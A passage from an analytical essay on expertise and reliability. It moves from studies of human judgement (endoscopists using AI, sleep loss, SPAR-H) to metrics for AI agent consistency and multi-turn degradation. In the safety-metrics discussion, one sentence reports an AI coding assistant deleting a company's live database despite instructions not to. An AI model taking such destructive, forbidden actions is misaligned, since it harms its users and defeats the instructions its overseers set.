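Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain when practice should produce good judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues that predict what will happen, and the person must have been able to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander sees within minutes whether the floor holds, but someone who forecasts political events over ten years gets slow feedback on a process that may have few stable cues, so she may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

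Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people feel confident in both kinds of environment. A professional may meet the conditions in some parts of her job but not in others. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but she may never learn how he was doing five years later. Her twenty years of experience are good evidence that she can handle a session, but weak evidence that she can predict how a patient will do in the long term.

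These findings strengthen the case for removing experience from Devitt's list of the parts of competence. They also show that experience is a worse sign of skill than people assume. An employer who wants to judge skill by experience would need to know how recently the person practiced and whether she ever found out about her mistakes.

### Endoscopists who worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by drawing a box around a suspected growth on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors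 who use such a system perform when it is off.

Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres that had introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the AI switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

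The unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a very large one. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI.

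Other changes during the study might also explain the result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies at these centres nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records don't show. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter.

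Some of the detailed results are also hard to explain by a general loss of skill. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, whereas that of the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. The two centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that had an unusually good autumn would probably have had a worse winter anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

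The detection rate with the AI switched on, 25.3%, is the hardest figure to interpret. It was higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the unaided rate before the AI arrived, although the difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant. We would see these numbers if the doctors had lost skill and the AI made up for only half of the loss, or if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find and the AI helped a little.

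Two other groups of researchers found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates maintained or improved them, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which may have hidden some harm from the AI.

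*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they need no laboratory test.

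| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last, although the researchers had expected some of the benefit to persist. The trial can't rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was turned off could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before, and the lower end is close to the Polish estimate. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

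Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In a comment, Osmani similarly doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In the terms used here, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but become less reliable on days without AI. The Japanese result counts somewhat against this explanation, because that hospital also ran aided and unaided examinations side by side and saw no decline.

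In the Polish data, years since graduation did not predict detection. In Norway, inexperienced doctors had higher detection rates than experienced ones in every phase, perhaps because they looked more carefully or overestimated the size of polyps. Kahneman and Klein's work would lead us to expect this, since an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually gets no feedback at the time.

The Polish result is a reason to test for deskilling, but it does not yet establish it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would switch between working with and without AI in random order. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian research, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet.

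### Sleep loss

Sleep researchers, unlike the endoscopy researchers, can randomly assign people to a worse condition and measure the effect. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, had 48 healthy adults live in a laboratory. Some could spend eight hours a night in bed for two weeks, others six or four, and one group stayed awake for three days. In the main test, which was very dull, participants watched for ten minutes at a time for a signal that appeared at irregular intervals and pressed a button as soon as they saw it. The researchers counted any response that took longer than half a second as a lapse.

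Lapses increased day after day in the six-hour and four-hour groups and had not levelled off when the two weeks ended. By then, people on restricted sleep were performing as badly as people who had gone without sleep for up to two nights. But their ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first few days and then hardly changed, even as their performance kept getting worse. So asking a tired person whether she is fit to work is a poor test, and it gets poorer the longer she has been short of sleep.

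Sleep loss affects reliability in particular. Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges (2001), in *Sustained Attention Performance during Sleep Deprivation*, found that sleep-deprived people's responses became more variable, with normal reactions mixed with long lapses. A supervisor who watched such a person for a minute might see nothing wrong. Average performance can also hide the problem in tasks such as driving, where a single lapse can do serious harm.

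Recovering from sleep loss can take more than three nights of normal sleep. Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003), in *Patterns of Performance Degradation and Restoration during Sleep Restriction and Subsequent Recovery*, gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed for a week, then eight hours for three nights. The three-hour group improved sharply after the first good night but did not get back to normal. The five-hour and seven-hour groups, whose performance had declined less, showed no recovery in the three days. The volunteers had forgotten nothing, and their impairment was entirely reversible in principle.

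### The inverted U

Many textbooks state that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph. They usually credit Yerkes and Dodson's 1908 paper, *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*. In that study, mice had to learn to enter a white box and avoid a black one, and got an electric shock when they chose wrongly. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but medium shocks worked best when the difference was harder to see.

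Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson: A Law for All Seasons*, traced how later writers turned the Yerkes-Dodson result into a general law. They replaced the strength of a shock with arousal, motivation, anxiety or stress, and the speed of learning with performance of any kind. The original experiment used only a few mice in each condition and tested none of these things. The law is also hard to refute, because a defender can say that a surgeon who did well under stress was below the level at which performance peaks, and that one who did badly was above it. Testing the law would require specifying that level in advance.

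A narrower version of the claim has better support. McGinley, David and McCormick (2015), in *Cortical Membrane Potential Signature of Optimal States for Sensory Signal Detection*, used pupil size to measure arousal in mice and found that the mice detected faint sounds best at intermediate arousal. The result is plausible for alertness and perception, but an employer couldn't use it to decide how much pressure to put on an accountant.

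The inverted U may also be wrong about recovery. If performance depended only on current arousal, someone who panicked would recover as soon as her arousal fell back to the level at which she had been working well. Hardy and Parfitt (1991), in *A Catastrophe Model of Anxiety and Performance*, proposed that when people are worried about the result, performance can drop suddenly and return only after arousal has fallen well below the level at which the drop occurred. They found this pattern in basketball players who were anxious about an important match, but they tested only eight, so it remains a reasonable hypothesis.

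### Marriage and divorce among hedge fund managers

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to divorce, so they have to study personal crises by observing people before and after them. Hedge fund managers are convenient subjects because their results appear as a number every month. In *Limited Attention, Marital Events and Hedge Funds*, Lu, Ray and Teo (2016) matched records of managers' marriages and divorces to their funds' alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to market risks does not explain. Investors usually take alpha as a sign of skill.

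In the six months around a divorce, managers' annualized alpha fell by 7.4 percentage points compared with the period before. Around a marriage, it fell by 8.5 points. At these times, managers were also more prone to the familiar mistake of selling investments that had gained and holding on to ones that had lost.

Marriage hurt performance much as divorce did, which makes grief or depression a less likely explanation. Marriage is usually a happy event, but it also takes up time and attention, and Lu, Ray and Teo conclude that the managers were distracted. They also found larger effects among managers who were already busy and those whose strategies needed constant personal involvement, which fits this explanation. A fund that mostly follows a computer model can presumably carry on without its manager for a few weeks.

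A bad run at work can strain a marriage, so the poor returns might have helped cause the divorces. Trouble at home also usually starts long before the legal event, so the baseline period may already have included some distraction, in which case the true effect would be larger than the estimate. Alpha is noisy for any single fund, so the finding concerns averages and would be a poor basis for predicting how one manager will do.

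The average manager's performance was still lower over the two years after the event. This is the closest evidence available to the case of Devitt's carpenter. The managers had the same training and experience as before, and it's unlikely that they had forgotten how to invest, yet they did worse, and for longer than "temporary condition" might suggest. An investor looking at a manager's ten-year record would have seen little sign of the decline at the time.

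### SPAR-H

Nuclear engineers need to estimate how likely operators are to make mistakes in an emergency, because a plant's safety depends partly on this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis). Its manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* by Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005), gives a base error rate for a task and a set of multipliers that adjust the rate for the circumstances.

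Supplementary guidance for the NRC's risk analysts sets out the calculation in five steps. The analyst first decides whether the task is diagnosis, such as working out why the pressure is dropping, or action, such as closing a valve. The base rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. She then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. In the third step she multiplies the base rate by the value for each factor. The last two steps adjust for earlier errors and set a minimum, so that favourable ratings can't make a person look practically infallible.

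For a diagnosis task, the manual gives these values for the factors closest to Devitt's model:

| Factor | Level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Experience and training | High | 0.5 |
| | Nominal | 1 |
| | Low (under six months) | 10 |
| Stress | Nominal | 1 |
| | High | 2 |
| | Extreme | 5 |
| Fitness for duty | Nominal | 1 |
| | Degraded | 5 |
| | Unfit | Failure certain |

People with degraded fitness can still do the task, but worse than usual. The manual's examples include fever, fatigue after long hours, drowsiness from cold medicine, and distraction by bad personal news. Unfit people cannot do the task, for instance because they have had a stroke.

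Take an expert operator who has to diagnose a fault, with every other factor nominal. In normal condition, her chance of error is

$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$$

or 1 in 200. If she is under extreme stress and her fitness is degraded, it becomes

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 5 \times 5 = 0.125$$

or 1 in 8, which is 25 times as high. If she is unfit, the method sets it to 1 regardless of her experience.

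A calm, healthy newcomer with less than six months' experience has an error rate of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. On these numbers, a plant would do slightly better to give the diagnosis to the newcomer than to the expert in her degraded state. Training and experience change the error rate by a factor of 20 between their best and worst levels, and stress and fitness together change it by a factor of 25, excluding the "unfit" level. The method therefore gives a person's condition about as much weight as her background. It also behaves like the product rule that the carpenter example seemed to require.

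Plain multiplication breaks down when several factors are bad. If the newcomer is also under extreme stress and has degraded fitness, the calculation gives 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 5 = 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are worse than nominal, the manual tells analysts to use this formula instead:

$$P = \frac{p M}{p (M - 1) + 1}$$

Here p is the base rate and M is the product of all the multipliers. For the newcomer, p is 0.01 and M is 250, so P is 2.5 divided by 3.49, or about 0.72. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of an error by M instead of multiplying its probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 250 to 99. Odds can rise without limit while the matching probability stays below 1, so the result is always a valid probability. The expert has only two bad factors, so her 0.125 needs no correction.

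Because the formula applies only from the third bad factor onwards, making a task harder can lower the estimated chance of failure. Suppose an operator with nominal experience has barely enough time and poor displays, each with a multiplier of 10. With only two bad factors, the method uses plain multiplication, and 0.01 × 10 × 10 gives a failure probability of 1. If the task is also moderately complex, with a multiplier of 2, the formula applies and the estimate falls to 0.67. Multiplying the odds in every case would avoid this.

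The fourth step deals with runs of errors. If someone has just failed at a closely related task, the analyst assumes that the next failure is more likely, perhaps because the person has misunderstood the situation. What the manual calls high dependence raises the probability of error from P to (1 + P)/2. For the expert in normal condition, the chance of error then rises from 1 in 200 to roughly 1 in 2. This is a larger increase than extreme stress and degraded fitness produce together, so the analyst's judgement about whether two errors are connected can matter more than all her judgements about the operator.

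The SPAR-H multipliers rest largely on expert judgement rather than measurement. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) acknowledge that the method's source documents don't clearly explain where the multipliers came from. They traced most of them to an older method, THERP, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. Swain and Guttmann had few data on errors in nuclear plants and often relied on their own judgement.

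The results are sensitive to the choice of multipliers. The expert's error rate would be 0.045 if the true multipliers for extreme stress and degraded fitness were both 3 instead of 5, and 0.32 if they were both 8. Multiplying also assumes that each factor adds a separate harm. If stress kept the operator awake, separate ratings for stress and fatigue may count some of the same harm twice.

SPAR-H is also coarse compared with the experiments. Van Dongen and colleagues found that performance got steadily worse with each short night, but SPAR-H has a single multiplier for everything between healthy and incapacitated. THERP doubled the error rate for very low workload, consistent with the left side of the inverted U, but SPAR-H has no penalty for boredom. SPAR-H also rates an operator's condition at one moment without estimating how long it will last, so an analyst can't use it to work out when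 the expert could safely go back on shift. Belenky's results suggest that three good nights might not be enough.

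## Measuring capability and reliability separately in AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, for instance by searching the web or changing a booking. Researchers can run an agent on the same task many times, with the same instructions and no memory of earlier runs, and count how often it succeeds. They can't test a reactor operator this way, because she learns from her first attempt at diagnosing a fault and is tired by her eighth. Capability and reliability are therefore much easier to measure separately in AI agents than they were in the Polish endoscopists.

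### Success once and success every time

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If the agent's chance of solving a task is p, and one run doesn't affect the next, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

and averaging over the tasks gives the agent's score.

Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Its chance of solving a task on all eight attempts (pass^8) is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 43%, while its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) is almost 100%. A steady agent always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 90% on both measures. Both agents would score about 90% on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) that ran each task once. They are the extreme cases,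 since any agent with an average success rate of 90% has a pass^8 between about 43% and 90%.

Pass^k depends on capability as well as reliability. An agent that always solves the same 43% of tasks has the same pass^8 as the erratic agent, even though it is perfectly consistent and much less capable. Their pass@8 scores, however, would differ.

Pass@k is a flawed measure of skill because it rewards luck. An agent that guesses at random on questions with four possible answers will get about 90% of them right at least once in eight tries. A high pass@k is better evidence of skill on tasks that are hard to pass by luck, such as writing a long, working computer program.

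### Twelve metrics for reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars with the same four concerns in mind. The paper turns these concerns into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs go the same way? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
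| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Tool failures; changed data formats and interfaces; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of harm |

Consistency and robustness correspond closely to reliability, in the sense of delivering what skill allows across repetitions and changed conditions. Predictability is a different quality. If a carpenter warns customers on the days when he is drunk, they can plan around him, but his work is no steadier.

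The usual engineering definition of reliability requires specified functions, conditions and time periods. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody has yet settled these for AI agents, which may encounter any web page or request. They therefore call their metrics a working measure and don't claim to have redefined reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In the other benchmark, τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers. Yao, Shinn and colleagues published it in 2024 and used pass^k to assess consistency. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

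Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero where possible. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They then repeated the tasks with simulated tool failures, altered data formats and five rewordings of each instruction. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

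For outcome consistency, they used the formula

$$C_{\text{out}} = (2p-1)^2$$

averaged over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. If p is 0.5, the result is 0, since a user might as well toss a coin to predict the next run. If p is 0.9, the result is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. It reaches 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The erratic agent would score 0.64 and the steady agent 1.

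Five runs is a small sample for this purpose. An agent with a true success rate of one half will sometimes succeed or fail in all five by chance, and its score would average 0.2 instead of 0. So the published scores are probably somewhat too high for inconsistent agents.

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low in every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

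Agents mostly coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but several became much less accurate on GAIA when only the wording of a question changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading a request does less damage on τ-bench because agents have few valid actions there, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different search.

The results for predictability were mixed. Calibration (how well stated confidence matches the actual success rate) improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination (whether an agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right) improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

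The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because they think an average would hide rare disasters, and they want buyers to treat safety as a separate hard constraint. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where severity runs from 0.25 to 1. An agent that committed a violation of the highest severity in one task out of a hundred, such as deleting a company's live database, as Replit's AI assistant did despite instructions not to, would score 0.99. An agent that committed violations of the lowest severity in four tasks out of a hundred would get the same score. Including a safety score of 0.99 would raise the average of almost any agent.

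On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. A language model judged the violations, so these results depend on that model's reliability.

### How far the metrics are independent of capability

Rabanser and colleagues describe all four dimensions as independent of raw capability. They accept one exception, since a perfectly accurate agent must also be perfectly consistent, but say current agents are far from this limit. However, accuracy restricts the possible consistency scores well before it reaches 100%. An agent with 90% accuracy cannot score below 0.64 for outcome consistency, and one with 99% accuracy cannot score below 0.96. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1.

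Very low accuracy also forces the consistency score up. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time must score at least 0.81, because it nearly always fails. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, and they think this is likely because the models kept failing. The same effect complicates their finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. That may be right, but a model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time also drops from 1 to 0 in consistency on that task.

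The Brier score, the only measure of predictability in the overall average, also depends on accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that knows its average accuracy and reports that figure as its confidence on every task scores 0.76 if its accuracy is 60% and 0.91 if its accuracy is 90%, although it is no better in the second case at telling which tasks it will fail. The robustness metrics avoid much of this problem because they divide accuracy under changed conditions by the agent's normal accuracy.

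The case for measuring reliability separately only requires that agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability, and the erratic and steady agents show that they can. The dependence of reliability scores on accuracy also does not explain the main finding, that reliability has improved slowly. Once an agent solves most of its tasks, further gains in accuracy should tend to raise its consistency and Brier scores, which makes the slow progress more striking.

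When agents differ in accuracy, it may be better to divide pass^k by pass@k. Of the tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, this ratio is the share it solves every time. For k = 8, the erratic agent gets 0.43 and the steady agent gets 1. An agent that never solves anything gets no score instead of a perfect one. Lucky guesses can still distort the ratio, as they do pass@k.

The study also covers only two benchmarks and uses one set of supporting software for each. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their temperature setting may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use, because the best accuracy sometimes requires a higher temperature.

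### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects language models by cutting complete instructions into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. One of the instructions was a math problem about a boy making snowballs. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

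The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. The researchers ran each version of each instruction ten times per model. Average performance was 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages. When the same pieces arrived as a list in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm.

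For each instruction, Laban and colleagues defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score, which is roughly what it achieves in its best runs. They defined unreliability as the distance from there down to the 10th percentile:

$$A = P_{90} \qquad\qquad U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

A model whose good runs score 85 and whose bad runs score 35 has an aptitude of 85 and an unreliability of 50.

Moving from complete instructions to a conversation reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%, to about 50 points. The contrast is smaller in points. The figures imply that unreliability rose by about 26 points, from around 24, while aptitude could have fallen by as much as 16. The more able models were also more reliable with complete instructions, but all the models were about equally unreliable in conversation.

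Four of the six kinds of task were pass-or-fail, and the way these measures treat such tasks favours this result. With ten runs, two successes are enough for an aptitude of 100, and two failures are enough to bring the 10th percentile down to 0. If a model goes from ten successes to two, the whole loss therefore counts as unreliability. If it goes from eight to two, neither aptitude nor unreliability changes. This treatment is defensible if skill means what an agent can do in good conditions, because the model can evidently still do the task. But a model has to fail nearly every run before its aptitude falls, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem that the models kept their skill.

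Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from about 18 points to 3 when the model received complete instructions, but in conversation about 30 points remained, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guessing at missing details, and then relied too much on their earlier answers. A small difference in an early message could therefore lead to a different guess and a different result.

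In another test, the user restated everything in a final message. GPT-4o's average rose from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored with complete instructions. The model had all the information by then, so the mistakes already in the conversation were probably still lowering its score.

### Retrieval and misread intentions

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval. Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the conversation experiment with and without retrieval in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*. They divided 750 questions that require several facts, and tested ten models with seven retrieval methods, running each combination five times. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer.

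The table compares conversations with complete questions. In the retrieval condition shown, the system searched using all of the user's messages so far.

| | Change in best runs | Change in worst runs | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | −4.0 | −3.8 | 16.5 to 16.3 |
| With retrieval | −1.9 | −8.2 | 13.4 to 19.7 |

With retrieval, the best runs hardly changed and the worst got much worse, a pattern similar to Laban's. Without retrieval, the best and worst runs both got a little worse. This seems to conflict with Laban's results, because those models became much less reliable without using retrieval.

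The difference may be due more to the difficulty of the questions than to retrieval itself. Without documents, the models averaged only 23 out of 100 on complete questions, and their worst runs scored about 15, compared with about 37 with retrieval. The worst runs without documents therefore could not fall much further. On most of Laban's tasks, the stronger models were nearly always right when they had the full instruction, so their scores on bad runs could fall a long way.

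Retrieval does add a new source of error, because a vague message makes a poor search. In one example, the user wanted to know when the Atlanta series of *Real Housewives* began. The opening message mentioned only "a certain series", and the search returned articles about a temple and a film. After the second message named the programme, the model gave the date for the New York series. It gave the correct date only when the last message identified the state. But the conversation still scored 11.6 points lower when both versions of a question retrieved every relevant passage, so poor searches don't explain the whole gap.

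The effect also appears in newer models than those Laban and colleagues tested. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna had the highest scores in Handa and Azad's study, but with retrieval it lost 5.4 points in conversation, and its unreliability rose from 11.4 to 16.4. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average, but its unreliability almost doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, because its best runs improved by about three points and its worst fell by more than four. Laban's percentages come from models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they should not be read as estimates for current models.

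Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance falls but dispute the diagnosis. They think the models can still do the tasks and are misreading what the user wants. They express this as

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

where C is the conversation so far, I is something the user might intend, and R is the model's response. P(I | C) is the chance that the model reads the user as intending I, and P(R | I) is the chance that it then gives response R. To use made-up numbers, a model that solves 95% of the problems it has understood, but understands the user only 60% of the time, will be right about 57% of the time if a misreading always leads to a wrong answer. This has the same form as the formula for the carpenter, with understanding the user in place of being on form.

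Liu and colleagues argue that larger models will not fix this, since any model that lacks information will default to what an average user would want. As evidence, they cite a "relative performance degradation" of about 60% in Laban's results, regardless of model size. They seem to have misread the figure, because the models Laban tested kept about 60% of their performance and lost about 40%. The share kept was still fairly similar across models, between 50% and 66%, so the error doesn't undermine their argument that size makes little difference.

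Missing information explains an early wrong guess better than a wrong final answer, because by the end of a typical conversation the user has supplied every piece. The models did well when they got the same pieces in one message. Liu and colleagues make a better point about the simulated user, who never objects to a wrong assumption, so a model may treat the next fragment as confirmation of that assumption. A real user might correct the model immediately by saying that she meant Atlanta.

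Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as a complete instruction before the main model sees it. They report that the mediator recovered much of the lost performance in a range of models. However, they built its guidelines from failures and successes on the same benchmark, so it may be tailored to the simulated user's habits and might help less with real people.

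Unreliability describes how results vary, and misreading is one possible cause, so the two explanations are compatible. If Liu and colleagues are right, a model in a vague conversation is like Devitt's compass near the iron nails, and the remedy is to make the conversation clearer.

### What counts as a model's experience

Training is the closest thing a language model has to practice. During training, developers use a vast number of examples to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. Training varies in amount, kind and recency, as human experience does. A model whose training ended in 2025 may have had a lot of practice at programming but none with a tool released in 2026.

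Training improves a model, but use after release normally doesn't, because the weights stay fixed. A customer-service model that has handled a million refund requests is no better at the next one than it was on its first day, though its owners may have learned a lot about which requests it gets wrong. A carpenter's 20 years of work, by contrast, both improve his skill and give customers evidence of it.

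A system can still learn from use if it keeps notes. Liu's mediator uses guidelines, which Liu and colleagues call "experiences", that another model draws from pairs of failed and successful conversations. One is to assume that a user who hasn't approved the previous solution isn't satisfied with it. The weights don't change, so this experience belongs to the system as a whole. Its owner could delete the notes and lose the benefit immediately, or copy them to another system that has never been used. A company that calls its agent experienced should therefore say whether it means the training, the notes or the time in service.

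The earlier part of a conversation is also a kind of experience, and Laban's results show that it can make a model perform worse. The user can then open a new conversation and give the model the whole instruction at once, without the bad first attempt that a person would still remember.

More training doesn't guarantee that an AI agent will work more consistently. Logan found that people's response times became less variable with practice. Newer AI models have generally had more training than older ones, but Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency even in the newest models they tested.

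## How machine competence changes during a task and over months of use

An agent's overall success rate doesn't show when the agent tends to fail. Someone who gives an agent a day's work needs to know whether it is more likely to fail in the first hour or the last, and a company that uses one for a year needs to know whether it will still work as well in the tenth month. Engineers have long studied both questions in hardware, and researchers who study AI agents borrow much of their mathematics.

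### Why software fails without wearing out

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If a waterworks installs 1,000 pumps and 50 fail in the first month, the hazard for that month is 5%. If 19 of the remaining 950 fail in the second month, it has dropped to 2%. In continuous time,

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{S(t)}$$

where S(t) is the share of pumps still working at time t, and f(t) is the rate at which pumps from the original thousand are failing at that time.

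Textbooks often draw a machine's failure rate over its life as a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate is high at first, while badly made units fail, then low and steady, then high again as parts wear out. During the steady period, a three-year-old pump is as likely to survive the next month as a one-year-old pump.

Many machines don't follow the whole bathtub curve. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, found it in only 4% of the aircraft components they studied at United Airlines. About 68% had a high early failure rate that then levelled off, and only 11% showed signs of wearing out. Replacing sound parts on a schedule can therefore cause failures, because each new part brings back the risk of early failure.

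A program's instructions don't wear out, but the program can start to fail when its surroundings change. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996 because it carried guidance software that had worked on the Ariane 4. The new rocket was a bad situation for the software, in Sosa's terms, because the rocket's greater horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside for it.

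Software can also degrade while it runs. In the Patriot missile system, a tiny rounding error in the clock built up while the computer stayed on. By February 1991, a battery in Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock was off by a third of a second. The battery failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error.

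### METR's time horizon

An AI agent can fail within minutes, rather than over months as a pump does, so researchers study its failures over the length of a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds in half of its attempts. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in only a few minutes.

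Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people between one second and 30 hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results. We can write the curve in terms of the odds of success:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

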